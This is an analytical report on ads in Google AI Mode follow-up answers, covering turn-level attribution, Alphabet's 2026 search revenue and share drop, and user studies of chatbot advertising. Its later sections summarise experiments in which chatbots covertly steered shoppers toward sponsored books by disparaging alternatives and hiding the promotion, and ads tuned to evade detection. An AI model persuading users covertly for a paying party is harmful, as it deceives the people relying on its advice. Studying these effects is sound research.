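Suppose, in a made-up example, that Google added a line for AI Mode to its advertiser reports. A shop pays $1 a click, and its ads appear on turns 1 and 3 of a conversation.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | AI Mode line in the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impressions | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Clicks | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Click-through rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
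| Cost | $300 | $60 | $360 |
| Sales | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Cost per sale | $50 | $10 | $30 |

If the shop makes $30 on each sale before advertising costs, it will conclude from the last column that it is breaking even and should bid no more than $1. But that bid is too high for turn 1, where 2% of clicks lead to a sale and each click is worth $0.60. It is too low for turn 3, where 10% of clicks lead to a sale and each is worth $3.00.

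The shop loses $120 on turn 1 and makes $120 on turn 3. It also misses any turn 3 clicks costing between $1 and $3, which would have been profitable on average. The click-through rate is the same on both turns, so the shop can't use it to spot the problem.

A shop that makes $20 a sale could make a worse mistake by pausing the campaign or cutting its bid to about $0.67, because it would see itself paying $30 for each sale. Either choice could lose it turn 3 sales that it was getting for $10 each.

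Twelve sales are enough to suggest that clicks on turn 3 are more likely to lead to a sale than clicks on turn 1. If both were equally likely to, turn 3 would produce six or more of the twelve sales less than 1% of the time. With a sixth of the traffic, the shop would have one sale from 50 clicks on turn 1 and one from 10 clicks on turn 3, which is too few sales to suggest a difference.

Nobody outside Google knows whether ads shown later in a conversation bring more sales per click. People may have narrowed down what they want by then, or they may be asking how to use something they already own. Rijo notes that Google has published nothing on how ads perform from turn to turn.

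The shop's actual report would be less informative than the table, because it would include ordinary Search too. If the same campaign also got 5,000 clicks and 200 sales from ordinary Search, at $1 a click and $25 a sale, the report would show 5,360 clicks, 212 sales and a cost of about $25.28 a sale. The shop would have little reason to suspect that some of its sales cost $50 and others $10.

### Whether automated bidding solves the problem

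Google's automated bidding sets a separate bid for each auction. If it used the turn as a signal, it could bid about $0.60 on turn 1 and $3.00 on turn 3, and the shop would not need a report by turn to set its bids.

Google has not said that its automated bidding uses the conversation turn as a signal. PPC Land lists location, device, time of day and past sales patterns among the signals it does use. Google's help page recommends automated bidding for ads in AI Overviews but does not mention turns. Automated bidding might still get most of the benefit of knowing the turn from the question itself, since a question about a case for a particular phone is better evidence of a likely purchase than a question about phones in general.

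The advertiser has no good way to check whether the system distinguishes between the turns. Many advertisers give the system a target cost per sale, but the campaign in the table meets a $30 target exactly even though it overpays on turn 1.

### Several ads and one sale

A report that separated results by turn would also need a rule for assigning credit when someone clicks more than one ad. Google Ads offers two rules, one of which gives all the credit to the last ad clicked. The other, data-driven attribution, uses past results to divide credit among the ads a buyer interacted with.

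Suppose the table above uses the last-click rule, and that three of the six people who bought after clicking on turn 3 had also clicked the shop's ad on turn 1. The shop paid for both clicks. Other ways of sharing the credit would change the cost per sale on each turn:

| Who gets the credit | Turn 1 | Turn 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last click | 6 sales at $50.00 | 6 sales at $10.00 |
| Both clicks equally | 7.5 sales at $40.00 | 4.5 sales at $13.33 |
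| First click | 9 sales at $33.33 | 3 sales at $20.00 |

The total is 12 sales at $30 in every row. Turn 3 is always cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from five times to less than two. A shop that stopped advertising on turn 1 because of the last-click figures might lose some of its turn 3 sales, if those buyers needed the first visit to become interested.

Ads can also influence people who don't click them. Someone might notice an ad for a Samsung phone on turn 1, ask about the phone's battery on turn 2 and click another Samsung ad on turn 3. Neither rule would credit the first ad. AI Mode's answer may also have persuaded the buyer. In Schwartz's test, the Galaxy Z Fold 8 appeared both as a recommendation and in an ad, so if someone had clicked the ad and bought the phone, Samsung could not have known whether the ad caused the sale.

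Google is testing a metric called Qualified Future Conversions. According to Search Engine Land, it estimates sales up to 180 days after someone interacts with an ad and is meant especially for businesses with long sales cycles. It could help a company value an early click that leads to a sale months later, but it would not show which turn of the conversation the click came from.

### What outside monitoring can measure

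Some companies measure AI Mode ads by running many searches and recording what appears. Adthena, which sells this monitoring, tracked about 850,000 US queries in the second quarter of 2026 and found ads on 5.8% of AI Mode queries. Its August sample had about three ads for each prompt that produced any, although Adthena may have run some prompts more than once.

Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic and advertising, published a much higher figure in August. It found ads on nearly 30% of "ad-eligible" AI Mode queries, PPC Land reports. Adthena counted all the queries it tracked, so both figures could be right if about a fifth of those queries were eligible for ads by Similarweb's definition. Both figures predate multiturn ads.

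Monitoring can reveal patterns that an advertiser's own reports don't show. Another Adthena study, covering 29 million queries, looked at ads above AI Overviews. PPC Land reports that these ads appeared on 21.9% of one-word car-related queries and 74.3% of four-word ones. A similar study of AI Mode could compare ads across conversation turns if the monitoring company also asked follow-up questions.

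But a monitoring company sees only the ads that appear in its own test searches. It doesn't know what real users ask next, how many of them click, or what the advertiser pays and earns. Advertisers can't easily fill in those details either. Adthena found standard Google Ads tracking codes on 99.8% of the ad links it collected, so a visit from AI Mode normally looks to the advertiser like any other Google ad click.

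Froggatt writes that American advertisers are instead watching for changes in click-through rates, click prices and behavior on their sites, and calls this "forensically close to hopeless". Adthena sells the alternative, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the missing segment in the reports supports it.

### What regional experiments can measure

An advertiser can measure whether its ads cause sales by switching a campaign off in some regions, leaving it on in others, and comparing total sales. This avoids having to divide credit, because the totals include every sale, even those from people who saw an ad and didn't click. But the test measures the effect of the whole campaign, since switching off the shop's campaign would remove its ads from ordinary Search as well as from every turn in AI Mode.

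Advertisers could run a narrower test by switching off only broad match and AI Max in some regions, but this would still affect ordinary Search and leave exact match ads in AI Mode. Google has been testing Campaign Mix Experiments, which compares several campaign types, budgets and settings at once, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). The tool makes such experiments easier to run, but it can't test AI Mode separately without a setting that switches AI Mode off.

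Even with that setting, a small shop would struggle to get a clear answer. Monthly sales that average 212 will typically vary by about 15 through chance alone, more than the 12 sales from AI Mode in the example. The shop would have to run the test for many months or pool its results with other shops.

Google introduced multiturn ads only in the United States, which made the launch a kind of regional experiment. A company that sells in both the US and Britain could compare how its results changed in each country after 28 October. But Google made exact match ads eligible for AI Mode at about the same time, and Thanksgiving sales followed within a month, so any difference between the countries might not be due to multiturn ads alone. Canada shares more of the American shopping season than Britain does, but Google expanded AI Mode ads to Canada in the same announcement.

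## AI Mode's revenue and the reason for more ads

Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors on 28 October 2026 that a search in AI Mode earns Google less than an ordinary search. Google announced ads on follow-up answers the same day. Search revenue was still growing, but more slowly than earlier in the year. The next day, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, had their worst day since they began trading in 2004.

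### Search revenue in the third quarter

Alphabet reports its search revenue under "Search & other", which also includes ads in products such as Gmail and Google Maps. Revenue in that category was $63.35 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September, up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which took the figure from Alphabet's earnings report. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, gives $63.25 billion, which is probably a typing error.

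Alphabet's Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second. If growth had stayed at 17%, Search revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher in the third quarter.

Some of the slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 comes from the comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier. Search revenue grew by 10% in the first quarter of 2025, 12% in the second and 15% in the third, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Measured over two years, growth was about 31% in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and between 28% and 29% in the third. Growth still slowed on this measure, but less than the fall from 17% to 12% suggests.

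Pichai said the number of search queries was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, and credited Google's AI features. Accounts of the results do not give the rate.

Alphabet's quarterly filing helps explain how growth in searches could speed up while revenue growth slowed. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, paid clicks rose 11% and the price also rose 4%. Clicks must therefore have grown roughly 12% or 13% in the first half, so revenue growth slowed because of clicks, not prices.

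If queries grew by more than 8% in the third quarter, the average query led to fewer paid clicks than a year earlier. If queries grew by more than 12%, the average query also brought in less revenue. Both thresholds are approximate because Alphabet's count of paid clicks includes Gmail, Maps and the Google Play app store. Alphabet doesn't report AI Mode separately in the filing.

### What Google told investors

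Schindler's statement is the only direct evidence that AI Mode queries earn less, and it came with no published figure for the gap. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) describes the lower earnings as Google's position "for now", which leaves open how long Google expects them to last.

*Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google named AI Mode as only one of the reasons for the slowdown. The $2.8 billion is therefore not an estimate of what AI Mode cost Google.

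The way Google counts queries may also link the two trends. Someone who used to run one search and read several websites might now ask AI Mode four questions. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, the same person adds three queries, and until October those three had no ads. Query growth would rise and revenue per query would fall, even if the person bought the same things. Google hasn't explained how it counts follow-ups, so it is unclear how much of the five-year high comes from this.

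### The fall in the share price

Published figures for the fall in Alphabet's shares differ mainly because they were taken at different times. The shares were down more than 10% in after-hours trading on the evening of 28 October, according to Love and Alba's *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (2026). At 9:35 the next morning they were down about 13%, at $281.37, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Alphabet's Class A shares closed that day at $283.82, down 12.6%, and the company had lost about $482 billion in market value.

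Investors had reasons to sell other than AI Mode, so that sum does not measure their opinion of it. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites growth below analysts' expectations and doubts about whether Alphabet's spending on AI will pay off. The company spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such purchases, was negative for the second quarter in a row. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) also ties the fall to AI spending.

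Alphabet is spending heavily on the computers that run products such as AI Mode, so news that AI Mode earns less per search makes the spending look riskier. Investors learned about the spending and the lower revenue per search on the same evening, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the one-day fall in Alphabet's share price.

### Why a conversation may earn less

The revenue from any group of queries depends on how many of them have ads, how many ads each one has, how often people click, and what advertisers pay for a click. AI Mode could fall short on any of these. Google has confirmed the lower total but has given no figures for these factors.

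The best-supported explanation for the revenue gap is that follow-up answers apparently had no ads before October. If, for example, half of all AI Mode queries were follow-ups without ads, the average query would earn half as much as an opening question. Multiturn ads address this part of the gap by putting ads in follow-up answers.

Many AI Mode questions may also give advertisers nothing to sell. Someone asking how interest rates affect house prices, for example, is not about to buy anything. Adthena found ads on only 5.8% of AI Mode queries, which is consistent with this. But Google could be holding ads back from questions where advertisers would pay to appear, perhaps to avoid annoying people while they get used to the product. Showing more ads would raise revenue only if Google is holding them back in this way.

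The number of ads on each answer is harder to judge. AI Mode answers usually have fewer than the four text ads an ordinary results page can show, but each sponsored unit in Schwartz's November test had four product cards. AI Mode may average fewer ads per answer but have at least as much room for them.

People may also click less because they have already found what they wanted in the answer. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, says in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) that people who rely on AI Overviews are not clicking on ads. The effect could be stronger in AI Mode, which gives longer answers. The slower growth in paid clicks fits this explanation, but it fits the others too. Google's claim that people click sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode at similar rates does not contradict Shah's, because both rates could be low.

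Google could earn more per click in AI Mode if sellers bid more for people who have already explained what they want. Google has not published AI Mode's click prices, and the 4% rise in the average price is for all of its search ads.

### One search and a four-turn conversation

An invented example shows how much ads on later turns could matter. Suppose 1,000 people each run one ordinary search for a vacuum cleaner, and 8% of them click an ad. At $1 a click, Google earns $80.

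Now suppose another 1,000 people ask AI Mode the same thing, and each asks three follow-up questions. Only 3% click an ad in the first response, so Google earns $30. If the follow-ups have no ads, Google earns only that $30 from 4,000 queries, or $7.50 per 1,000, compared with $80 per 1,000 for ordinary search.

The table shows what happens when Google adds ads to turns 2, 3 and 4, still at $1 a click.

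| Click rate on each later turn | Revenue from turn 1 | Revenue from turns 2 to 4 | Total for 1,000 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ads | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| 0.5% | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| 1% | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| 1.67% | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| 3% | $30 | $90 | $120 |

If people click on later turns as often as on turn 1, the conversation earns one and a half times as much as the ordinary search. The two earn the same if the click rate on each later turn is about 1.67%, a little over half the rate on turn 1. At lower rates, ads on every turn reduce the difference, but the conversation still earns less than the search.

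The comparison also depends on whether revenue is measured per query or per conversation. Even in the bottom row, Google earns $120 from 4,000 queries, or $30 per 1,000. AI Mode would still earn less per query than ordinary search, although each conversation earned more. Schindler's statement could therefore still be true even if multiturn ads made AI Mode the better business.

Click rates might also keep falling as the conversation goes on, because people tire of ads or have already found what they want. If each turn had half the click rate of the one before, the four turns would bring in $30, $15, $7.50 and $3.75, for a total of $56.25. More turns with ads would add little, since the total would never reach $60. For four turns to match the $80 from ordinary search, each turn's click rate would need to be about 73% of the previous turn's.

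A higher price can make up for fewer clicks. If only 1% of people clicked an ad in each later turn but advertisers paid $2 per click, the later turns would earn $60 and the whole conversation $90. Whether advertisers would pay that much depends on how close people are to buying by then.

The example assumes that every user asks three follow-ups and that every answer has ads, and both assumptions favor AI Mode. Many real users will stop after one follow-up or none. If ads appeared on only half of the follow-ups, the click rate on those would have to double, to about 3.3%, for the conversation to earn as much as the search. The example also counts revenue rather than profit, and Google has to pay for the computing behind each extra answer.

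### Searches that AI Mode replaces

Whether earning $30 per 1,000 AI Mode conversations is a loss depends on what people would have done without AI Mode. If each person would have run one ordinary search, Google loses $50 per 1,000 people. If each would have run two searches with the same click rate, Google loses $130, and even in the most profitable row of the table it loses $40. Google built AI Mode partly to answer questions that used to take several searches, so this possibility deserves some weight, although the later searches might have earned less than the first.

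But if someone would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, or not asked at all, the whole $30 is extra revenue. In the example with ads on turn 1 only, Google earns more overall if fewer than 37.5% of the conversations replace an ordinary search, because 37.5% of $80 is $30.

In this way, AI Mode could lower Google's revenue per query while raising its total revenue. The third-quarter results fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which AI Mode took revenue from ordinary search while other improvements, such as better ad matching, kept the total growing. To tell which is right, Google would need to compare how much it earns from the searches of people who have AI Mode and of similar people who don't. It has the means to run such a test but has not published one.

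### Whether the gap will close

Google and its supporters can point to earlier products that earned little at first. The closest precedent is YouTube Shorts, which are short vertical videos. In 2022 Alphabet told investors that Shorts slightly slowed YouTube's revenue growth because people were spending more of their time on videos that had few ads. Google then added ads to Shorts and improved them. By October 2025, according to Alphabet, Shorts in the United States earned more per hour watched than YouTube's traditional ads before and during videos. That took about three and a half years, so a similar recovery for AI Mode, which opened to all American users in May 2025, would take until late 2028.

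In Marketplace's report, Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, calls the fall in the share price an overreaction. He expects the third quarter's revenue problem to be temporary, since Google has usually worked out how to make money from new technology. AI Mode shows ads on only about one query in 17, which supports his view because it leaves Google a lot of room to add more. Google had also barely started putting ads in follow-ups. It launched multiturn ads four weeks after the third quarter ended, so the results don't show how well those ads work.

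Shorts is an imperfect guide to AI Mode, though. Google can put an ad between any two Shorts, whatever they are about, but an ad in AI Mode has to fit the question, so the space under an answer is harder to fill. People also choose precedents like Shorts because they turned out well.

The argument for a lasting loss is that an answer good enough to keep people from leaving Google also keeps them from clicking ads, however many ad slots there are. Shah says Google is "cannibalizing its own product" but has no choice, because a competitor would do so otherwise. On this account, Google's old revenue per search depended partly on people having few other places to go. Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in the same report that Google now competes with capable products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This competition limits how many ads Google can add without losing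 some users.

The search-marketing writer Duane Forrester also doubts that the slowdown is entirely temporary. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), he argues that all but one of the reasons Google gave for it are temporary, and that AI Mode's use is growing faster than its revenue. If people keep moving from ordinary search to AI Mode, a fixed gap in revenue per query will cost Google more each year. For example, if AI Mode queries earn half as much as ordinary ones and make up 10% of all queries, the average query earns 5% less than it would without AI Mode. If they make up 40%, it earns 20% less. Google would have to narrow the gap quickly to keep the average from falling.

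Part of the gap seems likely to be temporary and the rest lasting. Google can show ads on follow-up questions, and has begun to. It has less control over how many questions relate to something for sale, or how many people still want to visit a shop's website after reading a full answer. Nobody outside Google can tell which part is larger without figures for each.

Alphabet's fourth-quarter results will be the first to include multiturn ads, but holiday shopping and Google's other October changes will make it hard to tell how much the ads contributed.

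### What the timing suggests about Google's motive

Google disclosed a revenue problem in AI Mode and announced more ads there on the same day, so it is reasonable to suspect that it wanted the ads to help solve the problem. The example also shows the incentive, since follow-ups earn nothing without ads and even a 0.5% click rate on them raises revenue by half.

The fall in Google's share price cannot have been the reason for the ads, because Google announced them before the worst of the fall and must have built them even earlier. Slowing growth is a more likely reason, since Google's managers would have seen the quarter's revenue each week. But Google had been testing ads in AI Mode since May 2025, long before the slowdown, and had already put them into AI Overviews. Adding them to follow-up answers was an obvious next step for a company that makes most of its money from ads. Google might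 have launched them in October anyway, in time for the holiday shopping season.

Google's stated reason, better matches between people and businesses, may also be true. It is compatible with wanting more revenue, because Google earns money when someone finds an ad useful enough to click. No public document or statement shows how much weight Google gave to each reason, or whether the slowdown led it to launch the ads sooner.

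Rijo found no sign that Google was pulling back from AI Mode, given that it was expanding AI Mode's ads at the time. A report from the same week had briefly suggested that Google might pull back. On 30 October a user posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from the search bar in one browser session, but Schwartz could not reproduce this, and the user still had AI Mode in other sessions. One missing button is weak evidence of any strategy. Putting ads on follow-up answers is what a company would do if it expected people to keep using AI Mode and needed those conversations to earn more.

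## Whether users notice and accept the ads

Google says people are comfortable with ads in AI Mode. Shashi Thakur's October post, which Rijo quotes, cites the company's own research for this and adds that people find the ads "highly relevant". Thakur also wrote that click-through rates are "already similar between sponsored and organic [unpaid] product list items". Google published neither the research nor the rates, so outsiders don't know how many people it asked, what it asked them, or how close the rates are.

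Schwartz was unsure how to interpret the click-through claim. Product cards are mostly pictures whether or not someone has paid for them, and Schwartz asked, "what about the text links?" Thakur's sentence covers only items in product lists. It also provides little evidence about ads on follow-up answers, because Google was only just launching them.

Google made a similar claim about AI Overviews. When The Media Leader asked Dan Taylor whether Overviews might lower click-through rates, Taylor replied that people found the ads in Overviews helpful and that the rates were about the same as before. Neither claim shows whether people knew they were clicking on an ad.

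### What similar click rates can mean

The rates could be similar because the ads are relevant or because shoppers can't tell them from unpaid listings. A shopper who knows which pair of shoes is sponsored might still click either if both suit them equally well. But even Schwartz could not tell the two kinds of listing apart in one of Google's October layouts.

Both explanations can be true at once, as an experiment with e-books shows. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people to choose a book from a large catalog. One group used an ordinary search page. For each page of ten results, the researchers picked two books at random, treated them as sponsored and moved them to the top without a label. About 22% of the group chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. The sponsored books were about as relevant as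 the rest, since they came from the same search results, and hardly anyone could identify them, so we can't tell from the similar rates whether people accept ads.

Position also complicates the comparison. Paid products came first in the mixed carousels that people photographed in AI Mode, and shoppers tend to click early items more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any product would get a 4% click rate in first place and 2% in fourth. If an ad in first place and an unpaid product in fourth both get 3%, the ad is getting a quarter fewer clicks than its position would normally bring. Click rates could therefore be equal even if users are somewhat reluctant to click on ads. Google also hasn't said whether it compared items within the same lists. If it didn't, ads may look better simply because Google shows them to people who are ready to buy.

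To separate the explanations, Google could vary the label at random while keeping the products and their order the same.

| Test | If people recognize the ads and find them relevant | If people cannot tell ads from unpaid items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the "Sponsored" label more prominent | Clicks on ads barely change | Clicks on ads fall, if some people would rather avoid them |
| Ask people after a click whether the item was an ad | Most answer correctly | Many answer incorrectly |

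Google may already have some of this data. Its October test replaced the tags on individual cards with one heading. If Google assigned people to the two designs at random, it can compare their clicks. Sales and returns could also help, but only to show whether the products were suitable, because a person can be happy with a purchase without learning that the seller paid for the placement.

A longer experiment could also measure whether people who see more ads start to use AI Mode less. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment on an app platform's search page, covering more than five million people and 26 million searches. The platform showed one ad per search to a control group and different numbers to others, and kept each person in the same group throughout. This design can detect slow effects, such as people searching less often, which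 a click-through rate would miss.

### Whether people notice the ads

People look at product ads on ordinary Google results pages. Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, analyzed eye-tracking recordings of 2,776 search tasks and found that people looked at 99.7% of the ad carousels at the top of the page, though only 10% of clicks landed on them. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025), which describes the original recordings, also found that blocks of product ads drew more attention than ads that resembled ordinary results. A carousel in AI Mode may draw similar attention, but fewer people will reach it because it usually follows a long answer. Eye tracking also can't show whether people who looked at a product understood that it was an ad.

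Experiments suggest that many people don't notice ads in chatbot responses. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 Americans used a chatbot for about half an hour. Some got no ads, some got ads written into the chatbot's sentences, and some got the same kind of ads with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the response. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (AIhub, 2026), by the same researchers, gives the example of someone who asks for a diet and exercise plan and might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. Among participants whose ads came with the link, 49% did not notice any ads.

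Between 67% and 88% of participants who got ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but they often took these for ordinary suggestions. One wrote, "I couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not".

The result suggests that people can miss small ad labels, but it applies only partly to AI Mode. The phone and case ads in Schwartz's November conversation were picture cards in a separate block, with the label at the top. Someone who misses a link under a paragraph could still recognize a row of products with prices as advertising. But Tang and colleagues put ads in every response where the product was even remotely relevant, which gave people many chances to notice them.

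Salvi and colleagues tested a format closer to Google's carousels. Their experiments had 2,012 participants, all Americans who regularly read e-books, in five groups of about 400. Four groups chose a book with the help of a chatbot that showed its suggestions in a carousel, with one book in five sponsored. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if the person reported no bias.

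| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions, sponsored books first, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
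| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The score of 35.1% comes from a question about bias, so someone who saw a "Sponsored" label but thought the chatbot had been fair would score zero. More than 35% of people may therefore have seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Similarly, a person using Google AI Mode could recognize a sponsored card and still assume that AI Mode had picked it on merit.

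Asking people directly whether they saw a label can instead overstate how many noticed it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that argued about public policy, in which 29.5% of the control group remembered a label they had never been shown. If people in Tang's experiment made the same mistake at the same rate, the true share who noticed the ads would be about 30%, not 51%. This is a rough illustration, because labels saying "AI" are common and easy to misremember. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to point out the ads on a copy of the page.

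Software can be much better than people at finding ads in prose, at least when the ads are simple. *TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) reports that a basic classifier reached about 98% accuracy on responses into which a language model had inserted ads. It did badly on subtler ads, and the team then used improved classifiers to choose the version of an ad that was hardest to detect. Readers may therefore miss an ad even when the text contains an obvious pattern, and a company could remove the pattern if it wanted to. People who see Google's labels don't need to detect ads from the text.

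### Whether the ads change what people choose

In Salvi's experiments, the chatbot's words had far more influence than the position of the ads. Sponsored books had a 22.4% share on the search page and a 26.8% share when they came first in a carousel with neutral descriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to promote them raised their share to 61.2%.

The chatbots did this partly by presenting unsponsored books less favorably. They attached caveats to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave them only a flat description. Both tactics were more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was. Because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

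The group with neutral descriptions is the best match for the November carousels, since Google says that ads do not influence AI Mode's answers. If that holds, a sponsored block should have a modest effect on what people choose. But nobody in the experiment got a neutral carousel with "Sponsored" labels, which is what Google shows. The labels might have removed the sponsored books' small advantage.

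The results are more worrying for ads with text written by Gemini. If Gemini described a sponsored product enthusiastically and the unpaid product beside it dully, it would be doing much of what the persuasive chatbots did. There are too few published examples to check whether Gemini describes paid and unpaid products differently. Researchers could collect answers that contain both and compare the length of the descriptions and the number of caveats.

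With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to establish that labels don't work. Judging by the published standard errors, the real effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. A 12-point drop would matter to advertisers and shoppers, though about half the group would still have chosen a sponsored book.

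A more explicit disclosure than "Sponsored" may work better. That label shows that someone paid, but not that the text beside the product may be intended to sell it. In the policy experiment, people were less persuaded when the researchers told them beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. This result may not hold for ads, because shopping advice differs from political argument.

All of these participants were choosing a book that was priced between $3 and $10 and that they expected to get free. People might take more care over a $1,600 phone, but they might also rely more on advice because a phone is harder to judge.

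### Effects on trust

Ads that people don't recognize may not immediately harm trust. Participants in Tang's experiment rated the chatbot with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. They found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when its ads had the "Sponsored" link. When asked at the end about the idea of ads in chatbot responses, many called it manipulative. The lower ratings for labeled ads give companies an incentive not to label them.

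Salvi's experiments had similar results. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and they could change their minds after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. After the reveal, the share who kept their book barely changed among people who had used the search page. It fell by 3.2 percentage points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and by about five points in each group that had used a persuasive one. The group that had seen labels all along changed their minds as much as the others.

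People seem to mind a hidden promotion more in a chatbot than on a search page, but not very much. Most of those who had first kept their book still kept it after learning about the promotion. The AI Mode equivalent would be a shopper who learns after buying a phone case that the card was an ad. Google labels its ads, so that should happen less often than in the experiment.

Survey results are more negative. In an Ipsos poll of 1,085 American adults, 63% agreed that ads would make them trust AI search results less, and 24% disagreed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust in AI search could drop with ads, survey shows*. More than half also disagreed that ads would make buying things simpler. The questions were about ads in ChatGPT, and people may expect ads from Google more than from a chatbot that began without them.

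*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a smaller survey in which 48 people explained their worries in their own words. More than a third of the responses mentioned trust and objectivity, and about a fifth mentioned the risk that a model would make false claims about the product. Advertisers also have reason to worry about false claims when a Gemini-written explainer appears beside their ads.

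People may keep using a product even if they trust it less. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* found that 60% of people who use free AI assistants would stay with a version that had ads. Another 17% would pay to avoid the ads, and 17% would switch to an assistant without them. Zappi sells market research to brands, and people are poor at predicting what they will do, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Competitors clearly think some users will leave. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* reports that Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in February 2026 with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

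Google's word "comfortable" fits the Zappi result better than the Ipsos one. Someone who doesn't mind an ad under an answer about phones could honestly tell Google that they are comfortable with it and tell Ipsos that ads make AI search less trustworthy. Readers can't tell which attitude Google measured unless it publishes its questions.

### Position in the answer

People seem to prefer labeled ads at the end of an answer, which is where AI Mode usually puts them. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same short ad in four positions across 258 chatbot conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared pairs of versions and chose the one they preferred overall. They also judged, among other things, how noticeable the ad was and which ad they would click if they had to click one. Half of the 18,576 judgments were made with a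 "Sponsored" label on the ads and half without.

The researchers used these comparisons to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to one, so a score of 0.25 means a position was neither liked nor disliked. The scores for early ads below come from subtracting the other three scores from one.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, labeled | Overall preference, unlabeled |
| --- | --- | --- |
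| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Early in the answer | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

Setting aside ties and viewing order, the ratio of two positions' scores gives the odds that people prefer one to the other. When ads were labeled, people preferred an ad after the answer to one before it by about two to one. They liked unlabeled ads best late in the answer, where an ad can be mistaken for part of the text. Labeling made that position less attractive, perhaps because an interruption is more annoying when it is obviously an ad.

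Labeled ads after the answer also got the highest click score, 0.369, but people in the test had to pick one of two ads. In real use they can ignore both, and an ad at the end of a long answer may never appear on the screen. If the result did hold in AI Mode, Google would have little reason to move its ads into the middle of answers, since the end would be better for both users and advertisers.

The experiment also had no version without an ad, so a high score for a position means only that people disliked the ad less there than in other positions. The ads were typically 25 words of text in an answer of about 194 words, so a carousel with four pictures might have produced different results.

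### Depth in the conversation

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people notice, trust or resent an ad more when it appears on the fourth turn of a conversation than on the first. Ai and colleagues included some conversations with earlier turns, but moved the ad only within the latest answer. Salvi and colleagues report results for whole conversations. Tang's participants typically sent 20 messages, and the chatbot advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average, but the researchers asked for opinions only at the end.

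The effect could go either way. By the fourth turn, Google knows more about what someone wants, so an ad may be more useful. Taylor's remark about premature ads suggests that Google sees it this way. People may also have learned by then to recognize the "Sponsored" block. But repetition can be irritating, and people who recognize the block may scroll past it.

Google can't tell from its logs alone how users' response to an ad depends on the turn where it appears. It would need an experiment. Users who were annoyed by earlier ads, or who had already found what they wanted, may leave before the fourth turn, so a high click-through rate on that turn could simply mean that those who remain are more patient. The effect of depth is also hard to separate from the effect of repetition, since an ad on turn 4 will often follow ads on earlier turns.

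A good test would show each person one ad, on a turn chosen at random before the conversation starts. It would compare everyone assigned to each turn, including those who left before reaching it. Other groups would see ads on every turn or no ads. Differences between the single-ad groups would show the effect of timing, and the groups with ads on every turn would show the effect of repetition.

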